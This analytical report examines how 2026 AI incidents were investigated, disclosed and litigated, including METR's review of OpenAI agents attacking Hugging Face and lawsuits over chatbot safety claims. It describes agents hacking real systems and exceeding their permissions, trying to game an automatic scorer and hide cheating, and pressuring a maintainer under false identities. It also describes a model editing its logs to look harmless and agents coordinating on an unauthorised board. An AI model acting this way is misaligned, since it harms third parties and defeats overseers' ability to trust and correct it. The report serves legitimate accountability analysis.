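OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days on its premises between 29 July and 16 August. METR published their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

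The investigation changed the public explanation of the agents' motive. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's solutions. METR found that, within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. Agents that try to disguise cheating are more worrying than agents that just copy answers, because developers rely on records of what agents did. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

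In its August account, OpenAI agrees that most of the agents already had the correct answer, though it still describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. OpenAI drew partly on METR's work, so its agreement is weaker evidence than a fully independent account would be.

METR had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, most of them about what the agents did and why. OpenAI added the question about whether the benchmark itself had contributed. The investigation did not cover the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's response or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI also set the start of the investigation period at 26 June, which excluded the warning signs in May. OpenAI said it chose that date because a model first gained administrator access to the internal service then, but METR could not check this. The information most relevant to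 OpenAI's claims about monitoring therefore comes from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

Hugging Face published its own post-mortem on 29 July. Forlini (2026) describes it in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* as more technical than OpenAI's report and as including evidence from Hugging Face's systems. Forlini also notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents.

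METR's investigation also shows why an outsider needs to check whether the records are complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI shared 1,196 more broadly selected transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR then picked 100 messages at random from the board and checked whether its transcripts included the agents that wrote them. It estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. This check is useful, but even a perfect result on 100 messages would leave open the possibility that about 3% of the board's messages came from agents outside the dataset.

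The transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and it warned that it may not have caught all of the agents' mistakes. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, though Greenblatt puts its share of the activity at about 5%. As usual, METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR says that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its decisions about drafting and redactions. It stands by its findings, but the possibility that a company will refuse the next investigation shouldn't influence how the report on the current one is worded.

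### The Medicare portal

On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that its review so far had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack, but had found a small number of cases in which models used exposed credentials to get into accounts on other services. By 12 August, its security team had documented a breach of the Australian government's portal for Medicare statistics, in which an agent researching medical spending obtained non-public data. This made the July statement outdated but not false, because the review had been unfinished and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had accessed personal information.

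Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives unusually precise dates from documents tabled in parliament. The breach took place on 19 June, and OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare 83 days later, on 10 September. OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the breach and at least 29 more to send the email. It sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

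Press accounts conflict on the date of the breach. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated it to 18 July, while Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) says OpenAI waited nearly three months to disclose it. If the breach had happened on 18 July, the wait would have been less than eight weeks. The tabled documents fit Fortune's account.

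Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and criticised how it had sent the notice. The government opened an inquiry, which would also examine why Australian security agencies hadn't detected the breach. According to ABC News, officials weren't confident that they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, twelve days after the notice.

### Anthropic's revised explanation

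During cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's system cards had described milder reckless behaviour by Claude models, but its audits before release hadn't warned of anything this serious. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

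Nobody detected the break-ins when they happened. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's announcement. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, it found a fourth while gathering transcripts for METR to investigate. Preparing for an outside review therefore exposed an error in Anthropic's own search before the review began.

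In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after rerunning the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, from several points and changing the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote about its beliefs.

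This is a good reason to treat a company's first account of an incident as provisional. If companies had to understand the cause of an incident before disclosing it, the July disclosure would have come later. But readers who never saw the September correction would still think a configuration error explained nearly everything.

METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it more freedom than it had at OpenAI. The agreement runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR.

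Anthropic then widened its own search to about 481 million transcripts, and an AI system reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The company found no other incident of similar or worse severity. But on 9 October it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the tip was marked as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because the first covered only incidents of similar or worse severity and the tip was less serious than a break-in.

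### Two accounts of the UK test

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a failure in one of its tests. Claude Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm. Its *Incident Report* and Anthropic's statements agree on the basic facts but differ in detail and emphasis.

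| Question | UK AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model have internet access? | Yes, deliberately, with no instruction against using it | Yes, deliberately, unlike in Anthropic's own incidents |
| How much happened? | 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, including 2 actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | "A series of unauthorized actions" by Mythos 5 |
| What was to blame? | The model's persistence, along with flaws in the test and its monitoring | At first, a need to discuss how to test agents safely; in October, "a severe form of dishonesty" |
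| How did the risk rating change? | No rating given | From "very low" to "low" for misalignment |

Anthropic's initial response, in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), emphasised the test more than the model. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the model's actions as unauthorised. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had raised its risk rating before it reviewed the transcripts, though it thought its formal arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Raising the rating was sensible, because those arguments had not led Anthropic to expect such behaviour.

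The institute's account is more detailed about its own mistakes. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. But the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed. In August, the institute could not tell when the model understood that its actions were real. UK AISI later replayed the scenario and published the results on 23 October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Anthropic had found something similar in its own experiments with Mythos 5.

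The UK account also limits how far readers can generalise from Anthropic's September assessment. Anthropic wrote that in its four incidents Claude never tried to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents. In the UK test, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and some agents used accounts and instructions that another agent had left behind. Anthropic said clearly that its assessment did not cover the UK test, but a reader of that assessment alone would have too favourable a view of the model.

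The UK results are a poor basis for comparing companies because the runs were not independent. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance if every run were independent. But later agents built on what earlier ones had left, and most of the actions came from one sustained effort.

The institute was both the investigator and the organisation whose controls had failed, so it also planned an outside review by METR.

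### Eleven months without a safeguard

Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that contractors who rated and tested its models had used them without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is, this lasted from May 2025 until April 2026 and involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the records of what they would have flagged.

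Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while this gap was open. Because of the gap, it retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". A jailbreak test on the ordinary product could not have found the gap, which affected only the contractors' access. Finding it required listing every route to the model and checking which safeguards were active on each.

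Anthropic had another AI model search the transcripts it still held. The search flagged 62 that were not from deliberate safety testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. It also argued that serious help with a weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks. Both points are reassuring, but the evidence for the absence of harm comes from Anthropic's own review, which could not include deleted transcripts. Without the search's false-negative rate, outsiders also can't tell how many dangerous conversations it might have missed.

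### Why counts cannot rank developers

The number of incidents a company reports depends on how many occur, how many it detects and how many it chooses to disclose. In a hypothetical example, company A has 20 incidents and detects half of them, while company B has 40 and detects a tenth. If both disclose everything they find, A reports 10 and B reports 4, so B looks safer even though it had twice as many incidents.

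Search effort differs by at least this much in practice. Anthropic's second search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as its first. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that UK AISI had checked around 40,000 old transcripts, while OpenAI says its review spanned billions of training and evaluation runs. A transcript may not be the same unit as a run, and a quick automated scan of a billion runs could find less than a careful reading of a thousand.

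Detection is also uneven within a company. At Anthropic, an agent deleted a large number of computing jobs on an internal cluster, and staff noticed because the jobs were gone. According to ai.rud.is, automated monitoring did not cover that agent. If the agent had only read confidential files, perhaps nobody would have known. Public lists therefore probably overrepresent incidents that cause visible damage.

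OpenAI's German wiki incident shows how disclosure choices affect the number of incidents that are publicly known. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company's agents had filled a long-dormant site for software developers with roughly 17,000 posts. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the activity from the site's edit history. OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks but had not disclosed it because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Similar incidents still matter for estimating how often they happen. Days later, Fortune (2026) reported evidence of further affected sites, some of it from a university's public web statistics. OpenAI has since introduced a framework for disclosing such cases.

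Freedman and Hadfield overstated the case when they wrote in August that the public knew of the hacking failures only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. The wiki case is another exception. But outsiders can find only incidents that leave public traces, and the contractors' missing safeguards left none.

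Two independent lists of incidents can be used to estimate how many incidents both have missed. Suppose a company lists 12 incidents, outsiders list 6, and 4 appear on both lists. The company has found two thirds of the incidents that outsiders know about. If it has found the same share of all incidents, the total is 18. The lists contain 14 different incidents, so both have missed 4. This estimate would probably be too low, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists. Nobody has published lists complete enough to try this across developers. METR has collected 44 incidents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, and wants companies to track them systematically. It also wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. In its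 investigation at OpenAI, METR could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model involved, which the company had deactivated, and training was outside the investigation's scope.

Testing several models in the same situation allows a fairer comparison than counting their incidents. Anthropic did this with a simulated version of the Mythos 5 break-in. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they could do so less often in a real one. To compare developers, an outsider would have to run the same scenarios on every company's models, with the same tools, instructions and safeguards.

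## When a safety claim becomes a legal claim

Less than two weeks after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, 15 states demanded more openness from the company, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). By 23 October, ten states had sued OpenAI for deceiving the public about ChatGPT's safety. A court hearing such a case decides whether OpenAI's statements misled people about something that mattered to them, and it can do so without deciding whether ChatGPT is safe.

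### The elements of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, set out the usual test for deception in its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, and many states use something close to it. A representation or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances and is material, which means likely to affect what the consumer does. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was hurt. Some states require more, such as New Mexico, which punishes a misleading statement only if the company made it knowingly.

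The three-hour wait for ChatGPT's parental alerts shows how the test works. In early August 2026, OpenAI told parents on its help page that alerts were on once they linked accounts, and did not mention the wait. If the wait already existed, this was an omission. A father who linked the accounts one evening after a worrying remark could reasonably believe that the alerts would work that night. The omission was probably material too, because he might have stayed up with his child if he had known about the wait. OpenAI could reply that it promised alerts only in limited situations, but a parent could not infer a delay from that phrase.

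Courts consider the overall impression a message gives, so an accurate sentence on a help page may not make up for a misleading headline. If a company aims the message at a particular group, such as teenagers, they consider how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

Courts distinguish factual claims from puffery, the vague praise that no reasonable buyer takes literally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which is close to puffery. OpenAI's statement that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks is closer to a factual claim, because anyone with the tasks and some data scientists could check it. Many safety statements fall between puffery and factual claims. "Built with safety in mind", a line from OpenAI's page for parents, literally describes how the company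 worked and would be false only if it had given safety little thought. But a parent may take it to mean that the product is safe enough for a child.

A safety claim can create legal risk wherever a company makes it. Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) warns that Texas could treat blog posts and interviews as deceptive, and that calling technology "safe" could create liability even if the company meant only to describe its priorities. On that view, Lauren Jonas's promise of alerts within an hour, made in a television interview, could matter as much as OpenAI's launch post, which omitted it.

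### Deception compared with a defective product

A person who sues over a defective product usually has to show that an unreasonably dangerous design or inadequate warnings caused an injury. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, relies largely on claims of this kind. In a deception case, the state has to prove that the company misled people, but not that the product injured anyone. A company that openly warned that its chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm might defeat the deception claim and still lose the design claim.

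This difference affects which defences are useful. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) predicts that OpenAI will repeat Meta's arguments that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech, that the people harmed were already in crisis, and that the company has since added protections. The first argument is serious against a claim about ChatGPT's design but weak against a claim about advertising, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The second matters most when a plaintiff has to prove what caused a death. The third could persuade a judge that no further changes are needed, but it doesn't change whether the company's earlier statements were true.

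### What Florida's complaint offers as evidence

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named Sam Altman personally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence and strict liability. The state could therefore win on a product defect claim even if its deception claims fail. It is seeking damages, the return of profits and up to $10,000 per violation.

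The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) opens with a screenshot of the line "Built with safety in mind", according to News From The States. Its first numbered paragraph reads, in full, "Not so." The state also objects to OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission" and to a LinkedIn post whose web address contains the words "chatgpt-helps-keep-teens-safe-by-default". The "by default" claim is the easiest to test because it implies that the protection works without any action by a parent. Florida points out that parents receive alerts only if they link accounts. OpenAI could answer that the default protection is how ChatGPT responds to teenagers and that the alerts are an addition.

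Florida also alleges that advertisements showing ChatGPT helping to run a farm or fix a car omit any warning that it can make mistakes. OpenAI displays such a warning inside ChatGPT, so a court would have to decide whether consumers who saw the advertisements would also read the warning, and whether they would read it soon enough.

The evidence that these statements are false varies a good deal in quality:

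- Florida cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend*, which tested ChatGPT directly. This is relevant to what OpenAI said in the summer of 2025, but less so to a post from 2026, because OpenAI had replaced the model.
- A psychiatrist's study found that chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month 90% of the time. Florida's lawyers write that the chatbots included ChatGPT, but they give only the pooled figure, which cannot show what ChatGPT did.
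- In another example, a chatbot encouraged a supposed teenage girl who was hearing voices to go into the woods. The complaint does not name the chatbot.
- A study of medical advice found that people using AI misdiagnosed problems as often as people without it. This counts against advertising that presents ChatGPT as a good health adviser, though it does not show that using ChatGPT made their diagnoses worse.
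- For its accounts of the Raine case and of a shooting at Florida State University, Florida quotes complaints from private lawsuits. These are allegations that repeat other allegations, although the original chat records could confirm them.

Florida asserts personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It alleges everything else "upon information and belief", a standard legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but has not yet established. A complaint therefore often has strong evidence of what a company said but weaker evidence of what was true, and outside tests and internal records have to supply the missing evidence.

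Some of the allegations go too far. Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no "gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever", but OpenAI had begun predicting users' ages in January. Age prediction is a form of gatekeeping, though it is not verification and may work badly. The state also alleges that every investigation of adolescents' use of ChatGPT has reached the same alarming result. Within weeks, the Youth AI Safety Institute began tests in which ChatGPT generally did not facilitate suicide or self-harm, though the institute still rated it an unacceptable risk.

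### The eight suits of 14 October

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Coached Children to Harm Themselves* (2026) summarises their main accusation, which is that OpenAI led the public to believe that ChatGPT is safe and that the company puts safety first, while designing the chatbot to be "overly agreeable and feign human compassion". According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they also allege OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing.

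The allegation about testing may be legally the strongest of these, if the states can identify a specific statement. "We put safety first" is hard to disprove, but whether a company ran a test before release can be checked against records. The word "adequate" makes the allegation harder to prove, because a company can run every test it announced and still test too little.

As with Florida, part of the evidence comes from other people's lawsuits. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa cites suits by parents who blame the chatbot for a child's suicide and a teenager's death from a combination of drugs. The states also object that OpenAI sets a minimum age of 13 but does not require website visitors to prove their age.

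The states suing OpenAI want remedies that go well beyond correcting its advertising. 정 (2026), in *美 8개 주, 오픈AI에 소송⋯"챗GPT 안전성 과장"*, relays a Reuters report that Iowa wants up to $40,000 per violation, the return of profits, the deletion of users' information, and a halt to further testing of advanced models until an independent body verifies their safety. Some states want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are "aligned with human values". A judge who granted this would need a way to measure alignment, and researchers have not agreed on one. Restricting development is also a strange remedy for a misleading advertisement, which a company can correct by changing either the words or the product.

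The size of a fine depends heavily on what counts as one violation. Suppose 10,000 people in Iowa read a single misleading post. At the maximum rate, OpenAI would owe $40,000 if the court counted posts and $400 million if it counted readers.

OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) adds that the company requires under-18s to have a parent's permission and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. That average is weak evidence about the teenagers in these lawsuits, because it would still be under 15 minutes if 99 teenagers used ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and one used it for eight hours. OpenAI also says it wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". This is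 a fair argument about legislation, but it does not answer a claim that OpenAI's own statements were false.

No court has ruled on any of the allegations. They may all concern events before August, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, though the states told the court that the current version is not clearly less dangerous. Common Sense Media's findings about the teen version, published a week before the suits, may support that view. But a court has to compare each statement with the product as it was when OpenAI made it, so neither a test from September 2026 nor a new safeguard can prove whether a post from 2025 was true.

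### Texas and British Columbia

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October. Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, a ban on minors using ChatGPT, and a court-appointed expert who would have to approve new models. That expert could block a release, which no outside evaluator can do now. METR and the government institutes can only advise a company to hold back a model.

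One of the state's arguments could make black-box tests much more useful in court. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) quotes the allegation that ChatGPT "falsely represents itself as having human emotions and characteristics" to win users' trust. Texas is treating the chatbot's answers as representations to consumers, like an advertisement. If a court accepts this, a transcript in which ChatGPT tells a teenager its favourite colour would itself be the false statement, as well as evidence that the model broke OpenAI's rules. The state would still have to show that the statement misled someone about something material.

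Politics may have influenced the timing and the ambitious remedies. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued on 14 October are Republicans, and Ken Paxton of Texas was in a close Senate race when he filed. But 42 states led by New York are also investigating OpenAI, and ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that they are examining how well its safeguards work.

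British Columbia sued in September over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. Canadian courts will decide that case under their own law, so it will not settle what counts as deception in the United States.

### The Meta cases

The states are following a method that worked against Meta. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they weren't. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing addictive platforms.

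New Mexico's law allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the jury must have counted at least 75,000 violations. In August, a judge ordered a further $567 million in relief on the state's claim that Meta had created a public nuisance, which brought the total to $942 million. The larger part of the total was therefore not a penalty for false statements. TechRepublic reports that the court also ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including some that involve AI chatbots.

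New Mexico used two kinds of evidence that outsiders rarely have together. Its investigators first posed as children on Meta's platforms, much as persona testers do, and recorded the sexual messages they received. The state then obtained internal documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's records and question its witnesses under oath. One 2021 presentation contained an estimate that 100,000 children a day were sexually harassed on Facebook and Instagram. Meta accused the state of quoting selectively.

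The decoy accounts could show that the danger existed, but not how common it was or whether Meta knew. The internal estimate was relevant to both questions. Meta's knowledge may decide the case under a law that punishes only knowing misstatements, because a company that honestly believed its platforms were safe would have a defence.

Discovery in a separate federal case allowed an even more direct comparison between research and public statements. Court filings made public in November 2025 describe Project Mercury, a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs say that Meta ended the project and later told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Meta says it ended the project because the study's method was flawed. That objection would be reasonable if participants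 reported feeling better because they expected to. A judge or jury can examine the study and staff messages about it, but a reader of Meta's public statements would not have known that the study existed.

Discovery could settle disputes about ChatGPT that testers could not resolve. OpenAI's records should show why the testers' new accounts produced no alerts, and they could also contain the error rates the company has not published. But judges often let companies keep such documents confidential, so the public may learn about them only if a lawyer uses them in open court or a judge unseals them.

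Lawsuits also take a long time. New Mexico sued in December 2023 and won its verdict about 27 months later. At the same pace, the eight states would get verdicts in early 2029. OpenAI will have replaced the models in dispute several times by then.

Most cases never reach a verdict. In August 2026, Meta agreed to settle with nearly every state for up to $18 billion and to adopt stronger child safety measures, ending a trial over claims that it had made its products addictive to children. The sum shows that Meta thought the risk of losing was serious, but because the case settled, the court made no finding on which of the company's statements were false. Neither the settlement nor the New Mexico verdict binds an Iowa court interpreting Iowa law and OpenAI's words.

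### When a regulator orders outside checks

An outside check ordered after a deception case can still fail. In 2012, the FTC settled charges that Facebook (now Meta) had deceived users about privacy. The settlement order required an independent assessment every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC assessed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. But in December 2015, the Guardian had reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data collected from Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook has said it learned of this from the newspaper's journalists. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order.

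That history is a warning for the states that want independent bodies to approve OpenAI's models. The order gave the assessor a legal mandate, which METR lacks, but a mandate does not guarantee that an assessor examines the right things. A court would have to specify what evidence an assessor must see and what result would stop a release.

### Laws against false statements about catastrophic risk

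Consumer protection law doesn't apply well to risk reports because few customers read them before subscribing to a chatbot. California and New York have therefore passed laws that directly cover statements in these reports.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from these models or about how they manage that risk. Companies that also have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, and they may not mislead anyone about whether they do. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which the law sets only for these larger companies.

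New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law and to reduce the fines. The state's attorney general will be able to sue large developers that make false statements or fail to file required reports.

| Law | Statements it covers | Maximum civil penalty |
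|---|---|---|
| Iowa's consumer fraud law | Statements to consumers about a product | $40,000 per violation |
| Texas's deceptive trade practices law | Statements to consumers about a product | $10,000 per violation |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, and compliance with the company's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Statements in and about the safety documents the act requires | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

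The two AI laws have higher maximum fines, but probably for far fewer violations, because it is hard to count one false sentence in a risk report as a separate violation for each person who uses the product. Texas says investors value OpenAI at $1.4 trillion, and a $1 million fine is less than a millionth of that.

SB 53 also covers a narrow range of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. A company could lie about its parental alerts without violating this part of the law, although it would probably violate a consumer protection law.

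The law excuses a statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Anthropic's sentence about research acceleration, "but not yet by a factor of 2", would be a hard case. Anthropic could defend it as literally true, while a state lawyer could argue that it was misleading because it omitted the private version's admission that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. Both arguments would depend on the unredacted report, which the attorney general could demand but ordinary readers can't see.

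### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

One of the first public accusations under SB 53 was that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as the first to reach the framework's "High" level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level, to prevent the model from deceiving people or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If that is true, any statement that OpenAI had complied with the framework was misleading.

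OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It described the framework's wording as ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on long tasks. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

The disagreement is partly about the framework's wording and partly about evidence. If the framework set two conditions, OpenAI needed the safeguards only if the model met both, and an outsider would have to examine OpenAI's tests of autonomy to check whether it did. If the framework set one condition, those tests are irrelevant. The ambiguity helps OpenAI with the law's good-faith exception, but it is a poor excuse because OpenAI wrote the framework and could have clarified it before the release. The Midas Project can't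 sue OpenAI for a penalty under SB 53, so its complaint has legal force only if the attorney general acts on it.

### Federal regulators and investors

The FTC also requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, a rule that is especially useful against claims about detectors. In 2025, the agency took action against Workado, which had advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. Independent testing found that it was 53% accurate on general text. According to the FTC, Workado's model was trained only on academic writing, so this was a failure of external validity. The settlement requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any future claim about how well its detectors work.

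The same rule would apply if OpenAI or Meta published an accuracy figure for age prediction or alerts. The rule is much harder to apply to a phrase like "designed to reduce exposure", because it states a purpose without specifying a level of performance that a regulator could require the company to prove.

The FTC can also demand information without suing anyone. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. Such orders can require companies to hand over internal test results, though the agency does not have to publish what it receives.

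Investors have their own legal protection. In 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had lied about how they used AI. Those cases concerned the advisers' abilities, but the same principle covers a safety statement that would matter to someone deciding whether to buy shares. Florida sued OpenAI weeks before the company's planned stock market listing, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. A company that sells shares to the public can be liable to buyers for a material falsehood in its registration documents even if it did not intend to deceive them. Anthropic's admission that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for research acceleration appeared in such a document, where leaving out a known risk can also lead to liability.

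## Whether pressure changes when and what companies disclose

Companies sued over safety often announce new protections within days, but the lawsuit may not be the cause. OpenAI's protections for teenagers are a useful test case because they followed a prominent lawsuit and the company published dated plans for most of them.

### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. On 26 August, his parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI could have blocked such conversations, as it blocks requests for copyrighted material. In November, OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms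 of use.

The parents also wanted OpenAI to verify every user's age, require parental consent and offer parental controls for minors, and automatically end conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. OpenAI has met these demands only in part. It predicts most users' ages without verifying them, its parental controls are optional, and ChatGPT keeps talking to a teenager in crisis. There is an argument for continuing the conversation, since a chatbot that ends it can no longer suggest a hotline. But the differences show that the lawsuit didn't determine what OpenAI built, though it may have affected the timing.

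### What the dates can show

| Date | Lawsuit, hearing or law | OpenAI's step |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | A post on ChatGPT's weaknesses that promises parental controls "soon" |
| 2 September 2025 | | A plan for the next 120 days, with parental controls due within a month |
| 16 September 2025 | Adam's father testifies at a Senate hearing | A plan to predict users' ages |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Parental controls launch |
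| January 2026 | A California law on companion chatbots takes effect | Age prediction begins |
| 18 August 2026 | Meta settles with nearly every state in the same month | ChatGPT for Teens launches |

The strongest evidence that pressure mattered comes from OpenAI. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day of the lawsuit, says the company had planned to share more after its next major update. It decided to do so early because of "recent heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT in the midst of acute crises", though it did not mention the lawsuit.

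News coverage may have been the more immediate cause. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the post appeared after the first news stories about the lawsuit. Another possible trigger was a study published the same day in *Psychiatric Services*, which found that chatbots answered some questions about suicide inconsistently (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2025). But the study also covered Google's and Anthropic's chatbots, so it put no special pressure on OpenAI.

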